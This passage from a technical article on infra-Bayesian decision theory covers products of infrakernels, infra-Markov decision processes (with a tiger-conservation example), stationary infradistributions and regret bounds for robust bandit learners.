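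These results cover only part of what an infradistribution does. Intervals for events contain less information than the functional h. The original three-state belief, with corners (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), gives the three states probability intervals of [0.1, 0.6], [0.2, 0.3] and [0.2, 0.6]. A bet that pays 1 in state 1 and 5 in state 2 is worth 1.6 under every distribution in the belief. But (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) also fits the intervals, and under that distribution the bet is worth 1.2. Edalat and colleagues also condition each distribution separately, so their updates can conflict with earlier plans in a way the infra-Bayesian update prevents.

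Both approaches have working programs, though neither program covers the whole theory. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, present IMP, a language for credal sets embedded in Haskell. IMP compiles a program into a binary decision diagram, which records how combinations of true/false draws lead to each result. A coin of unknown bias is a variable in the diagram whose weight is left unspecified, and the same diagram supports exact calculation, differentiation and interval bounds. Like their earlier work, IMP tracks named sources of uncertainty, but it handles sets of probability distributions, not general a-measures. The program by Aryal and colleagues does use a-measures. They see their work as sharing an emphasis on finite representation with that of Edalat and colleagues, but their own setting is finite, so they don't need the limits and approximations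 of domain theory.

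## Sequences of kernels and their use in learning theory

An agent that acts repeatedly needs a belief about its whole future, and semidirect products build one step by step. Let X₀, X₁, X₂, … be the spaces of outcomes at successive steps, and let the infrakernel Kₙ give the belief about step n + 1 when the agent knows everything up to step n. Appel and Kosoy fold these kernels into a single kernel Jₙ:

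J₀ = K₀ and Jₙ₊₁(x₀) = Jₙ(x₀) ⋉ Kₙ₊₁(x₀, ·)

For each starting point x₀, Jₙ(x₀) is a joint belief about steps 1 to n + 1. If the agent is unsure of the starting point and has a belief h about it, attaching K₀, K₁, …, Kₙ to h in turn gives the same joint belief as h⋉Jₙ.

### Infinitely many steps

A payoff function on infinite histories may depend on every step, so no Jₙ can value it directly. Appel and Kosoy choose a non-empty compact set Cᵢ of outcomes for each step i, fill the unseen tail of the history with the worst values from these sets, and take a limit:

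J∞(x₀)(f) = limit as n → ∞ of Jₙ(x₀)(fₙ)

where fₙ(x₁, …, xₙ₊₁) is the lowest payoff that f gives to any history that begins x₁, …, xₙ₊₁ and continues within Cₙ₊₂, Cₙ₊₃, and so on.

For example, suppose a gambler tosses a coin forever, and before each toss Murphy picks a chance of heads between 0.2 and 0.6. The nth toss pays 1/2ⁿ if it lands heads. Murphy always picks 0.2, so the whole bet is worth 0.2. The table shows the values when every set Cᵢ contains only tails and when every Cᵢ contains only heads.

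| Tosses valued so far | Later tosses filled with tails | Later tosses filled with heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.1998 | 0.2008 |

The limit does not depend on the choice of compact sets. For any ε > 0, allowing an error of ε/2 at the first step, ε/4 at the second and so on gives compact sets for the successive steps whose product is an ε-almost-support for every Jₙ(x₀). Enlarging these sets to include both choices being compared keeps their product compact, so f is uniformly continuous on it, and changing only the distant tail changes f by at most ε. The two versions of fₙ then differ by at most ε on the almost-support and by at most 2‖f‖ elsewhere, so their values under Jₙ(x₀) differ by at most ε + 2ε‖f‖.

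The limit exists because the truncated values are bounded and almost nondecreasing. If the tail sets are the almost-supports themselves, evaluating one more step replaces a worst outcome in Cₙ₊₂ with a worst-case expectation, which can be lower only because of the small mass outside Cₙ₊₂.

Filling the tail from the whole space instead of a compact set could make fₙ discontinuous. For example, let x lie in [0, 1], let the next outcome k be any whole number, and let the payoff be −min(1, kx). The worst-case payoff over k is 0 when x = 0 but −1 for every positive x.

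### Constants and multiplying masses

Appel and Kosoy assume that every Kₙ is C-additive. Later steps then leave the value of bets on earlier steps unchanged, as with a single semidirect product, so projecting J∞ to the first n + 1 steps gives Jₙ.

Without C-additivity, a belief about tomorrow could depend on how many further days the agent thinks about. Suppose that at every step Murphy can choose any total mass from 1 to 2, with no offset. A sure loss of 1 is worth −2 after one step, −4 after two and −2ⁿ after n, so the limit doesn't exist. Each of these kernels has Lipschitz constant 2, and the constants multiply across steps. C-additive kernels have Lipschitz constant 1, so the product stays at 1.

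The construction does not require C-additivity. Appel and Kosoy later proved that a possibly infinite limit exists if every kernel is 1-Lipschitz and never lowers a constant, meaning that K(x)(c) ≥ c. They also replaced pointwise convergence with a weaker condition that allows upward jumps away from a limit point. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the kernels must also send the constant 1 to 1. Cohomogeneous kernels satisfy the conditions on constants because they return every constant in that range unchanged.

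### Infra-Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that observes a state, takes an action and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. An infra-MDP replaces these probabilities with a crisp infrakernel K from states and actions to next states, and adds a starting infradistribution over states. In an infra-POMDP, the partially observed version, K gives a joint belief about the next state and an observation, and the agent sees only the observation.

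A policy π chooses each action based on the history of actions and observations. Once π is fixed, each step has an infrakernel in which π supplies the action and K the belief about what follows. These kernels are crisp and therefore C-additive, so their infinite product exists. Projecting out the hidden states leaves a belief about the agent's entire sequence of actions and observations.

*Crisp supra decision processes* presents the same construction in terms of losses, so the worst case is a supremum, hence the name "supra". It describes Murphy's strategy as a copolicy, a rule that maps each history to a distribution for the next state from the set that K allows. K depends only on the current state and action, but Murphy's choice may depend on the entire history. When the agent observes the state, each copolicy is an ordinary environment. The set of these environments determines a crisp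 causal law, which maps each policy to a credal set over histories.

In the article's example, conservationists choose each year whether to manage a tiger population or do nothing. If they manage it, the chance of extinction is 0.06. If they do nothing, the chance is 0.2 when the connectivity between subpopulations is 25% and 0.08 when it is 50%. They can't measure connectivity well and it changes over time, so Murphy may choose any chance from 0.08 to 0.2 in each year they do nothing. Extinction is permanent.

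To compare policies, suppose that a year that begins with tigers is worth 1, management costs 0.2, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Because K is crisp, the current reward and the discount come outside the worst-case expectation. If Vₙ(s) is the best guaranteed value in state s at step n, and r(s, a) is the reward for action a, then

Vₙ(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ·K(s, a)(Vₙ₊₁)]

The calculation starts from the last year and works backwards. Extinction is worth 0, so Murphy always picks 0.2 when the conservationists do nothing.

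| Years left | Do nothing this year | Manage this year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 1.646 |
| 3 | 2.238 | 2.255 |
| No limit | 4.740 | 5.195 |

Management is worth its cost when at least three years remain. If the conservationists knew that the chance of extinction without management was always 0.08, they would do better never to manage, which would give a value of 5.814.

Each step requires minimising a linear function over K(s, a), which is easy if the set has a modest number of corners. The recursion printed in *Crisp supra decision processes* leaves out the current loss and the discount, so it minimises only the loss at the final step. For an unlimited horizon with finitely many states and actions, the article proves Appel and Kosoy's result that some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Switching at any time to a policy that is optimal from the current state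 never increases the worst-case expected loss, and repeating the switch produces an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

Infra-MDPs also let an agent ignore detail safely. Suppose an ordinary MDP has separate states for tigers with 25% and 50% connectivity. Merging the two states produces the range from 0.08 to 0.2, because Murphy may pick either original state or a mixture of them. Any guarantee a policy has in the merged process also holds in the detailed one.

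Every crisp causal law comes from some infra-POMDP. In the construction, each hidden state pairs the history so far with an environment compatible with the law. Murphy picks the environment at the start, and all later transitions have ordinary probabilities. This moves all the Knightian uncertainty into the starting belief but makes the state space very large.

### Stationary infradistributions

An ordinary Markov chain often settles into a stationary distribution, which one more step leaves unchanged. Appel and Kosoy prove a version for crisp infrakernels from a Polish space X to itself. Give X a complete distance under which no two points are more than 1 apart, and suppose there is a number c < 1 such that, for all x and x′,

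Hausdorff distance between the sets K(x) and K(x′) ≤ c·d(x, x′)

where the Hausdorff distance uses the KR distance between distributions. There is then exactly one crisp infradistribution S with K∗(S) = S, and applying K repeatedly to any crisp infradistribution converges to S.

The proof shows that pushing beliefs forward through K is a contraction. If f has Lipschitz constant 1, then x ↦ K(x)(f) has Lipschitz constant at most c, because the sets K(x) and K(x′) are close enough. Because the functionals are crisp, we can take the factor c outside, so the pushforwards of two beliefs are at most c times as far apart as the beliefs themselves. The space of crisp infradistributions is complete, so Banach's fixed-point theorem gives S.

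Suppose a machine has two states, 0 and 1, at distance 1 from each other. From state 0 it moves to state 1 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and from state 1 it moves to state 0 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. After one step, the chance of being in state 1 lies in [0.1, 0.3] if the machine started in state 0 and in [0.6, 0.8] if it started in state 1. The Hausdorff distance between these intervals is 0.5, so c = 0.5.

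If the chance of state 1 now lies in [l, u], then after one step it lies in

[0.1 + 0.5l, 0.3 + 0.5u]

The stationary interval solves l = 0.1 + 0.5l and u = 0.3 + 0.5u, which gives [0.2, 0.6]. If an agent starts out certain of state 0, its first three intervals are [0.1, 0.3], [0.15, 0.45] and [0.175, 0.525]. If it starts out completely ignorant, they are [0.1, 0.8], [0.15, 0.7] and [0.175, 0.65]. In both cases, each step halves the distance between each endpoint and its limit.

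The contraction condition fails for a two-state machine that always switches state. A fair coin and complete ignorance are both stationary for this machine, and a belief that starts out certain of the state alternates forever between state 0 and state 1. If a kernel brings beliefs closer only after several steps, one can apply the theorem to the composite of those steps.

### What learning theory needs

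Learning theorists use these objects as hypotheses. A typical guarantee bounds the learner's regret, which is the gap between T times the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis and the learner's expected total payoff over T rounds. Regret grows more slowly than T whichever hypothesis in a known class is true. The benchmark is an agent that knows the true hypothesis but can't foresee Murphy's choices.

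Most of this work needs only crisp beliefs. In *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb takes crisp causal laws as hypotheses. She can assume convexity without loss of generality, since adding mixtures never changes a worst case. An optimal policy exists because worst-case expected loss is continuous on the space of policies, which is compact when there are finitely many actions and observations. Gelb's basic result concerns agents whose discount factor approaches 1. If some family of policies learns every law in a countable class, then so does any family that is optimal for a prior giving each law positive probability.

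A reader found it strange to put an ordinary prior on laws, when the reason for using a law is that the agent can't assign probabilities. Kosoy replied that one could start from a simplicity prior over hypotheses too complex to compute with, then replace each hypothesis with a tractable law that describes it more coarsely, giving the law that hypothesis's weight. She also pointed out that an infradistribution over laws could replace the prior, making average regret and worst-case regret both special cases.

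Bandits are the simplest setting for a regret guarantee. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set of outcomes, and measures regret against the best lower prevision of any arm. A hypothesis is in effect a crisp infrakernel from arms to outcomes. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study a linear case in which the arms and outcomes each form a ball. Each hypothesis requires the mean outcome to satisfy linear equations that depend on the arm, and the reward is also linear. Only the mean matters, so Murphy can choose a point from a flat slice of the outcome ball instead of choosing among infinitely many distributions. The slice is convex and compact, so it always contains a point that minimizes expected reward.

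A simple version of their learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arms and mean outcomes it has evidence for. It first tries any arm for which the ellipsoid contains no possible mean. Otherwise it plays the arm with the best worst case over the means in the ellipsoid, and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome over a block of rounds falls outside it. The learner is optimistic because it may not yet have seen Murphy's worst option, but missing that option does no harm if Murphy never uses it. A refined learner runs in polynomial time with a regret rate close to the best possible. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slight generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so convexity alone does not make the problem tractable.

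Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) treats more general classes of maps from actions to credal sets. Its central quantity, the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, is the value of a game in which the learner chooses a distribution over actions and an adversary chooses a distribution over hypotheses under which those actions have high regret. The adversary's hypotheses must be hard to distinguish from the learner's current model, in the sense that their average squared distance from it stays within a limit. A hypothesis at twice the limit can therefore still receive weight 1/2, and then contributes half its regret. One can also replace the limit with a penalty on information and optimise the size of the penalty, which is a form of convex duality. The paper assumes a compact hypothesis class when it relates such quantities. When proving upper bounds,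 the learner's current model can be taken to be an ordinary probabilistic one, even though the hypotheses are set-valued.

These arguments don't involve offsets, because the learners estimate credal sets from data and don't update an infradistribution after each observation. They therefore don't have to carry forward the value of ruled-out branches.

The program by Aryal and colleagues does carry that value forward. With finitely many a-measures, the value of a policy is the minimum of finitely many affine functions, which is the simplest form of the duality. For bandits, the program summarises the history by how often each arm was pulled and how often it gave a reward. The main learning experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has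 an ordinary prior over the order of the arms, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agent has a prior over both and chooses greedily.

| Probability that a world is risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 609.6 | 0.650 |
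| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.015 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in risky worlds comes entirely from the Bayesian agent's bad prior, since a Bayesian agent with the right prior does equally well. In safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 such pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent almost never takes the better arm, because the risky hypothesis continues to determine its worst case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret grows linearly, unlike the regret in the bandit theorems. Their program handles only problems whose state does not change, and they leave multi-step decisions under Knightian uncertainty to future work.
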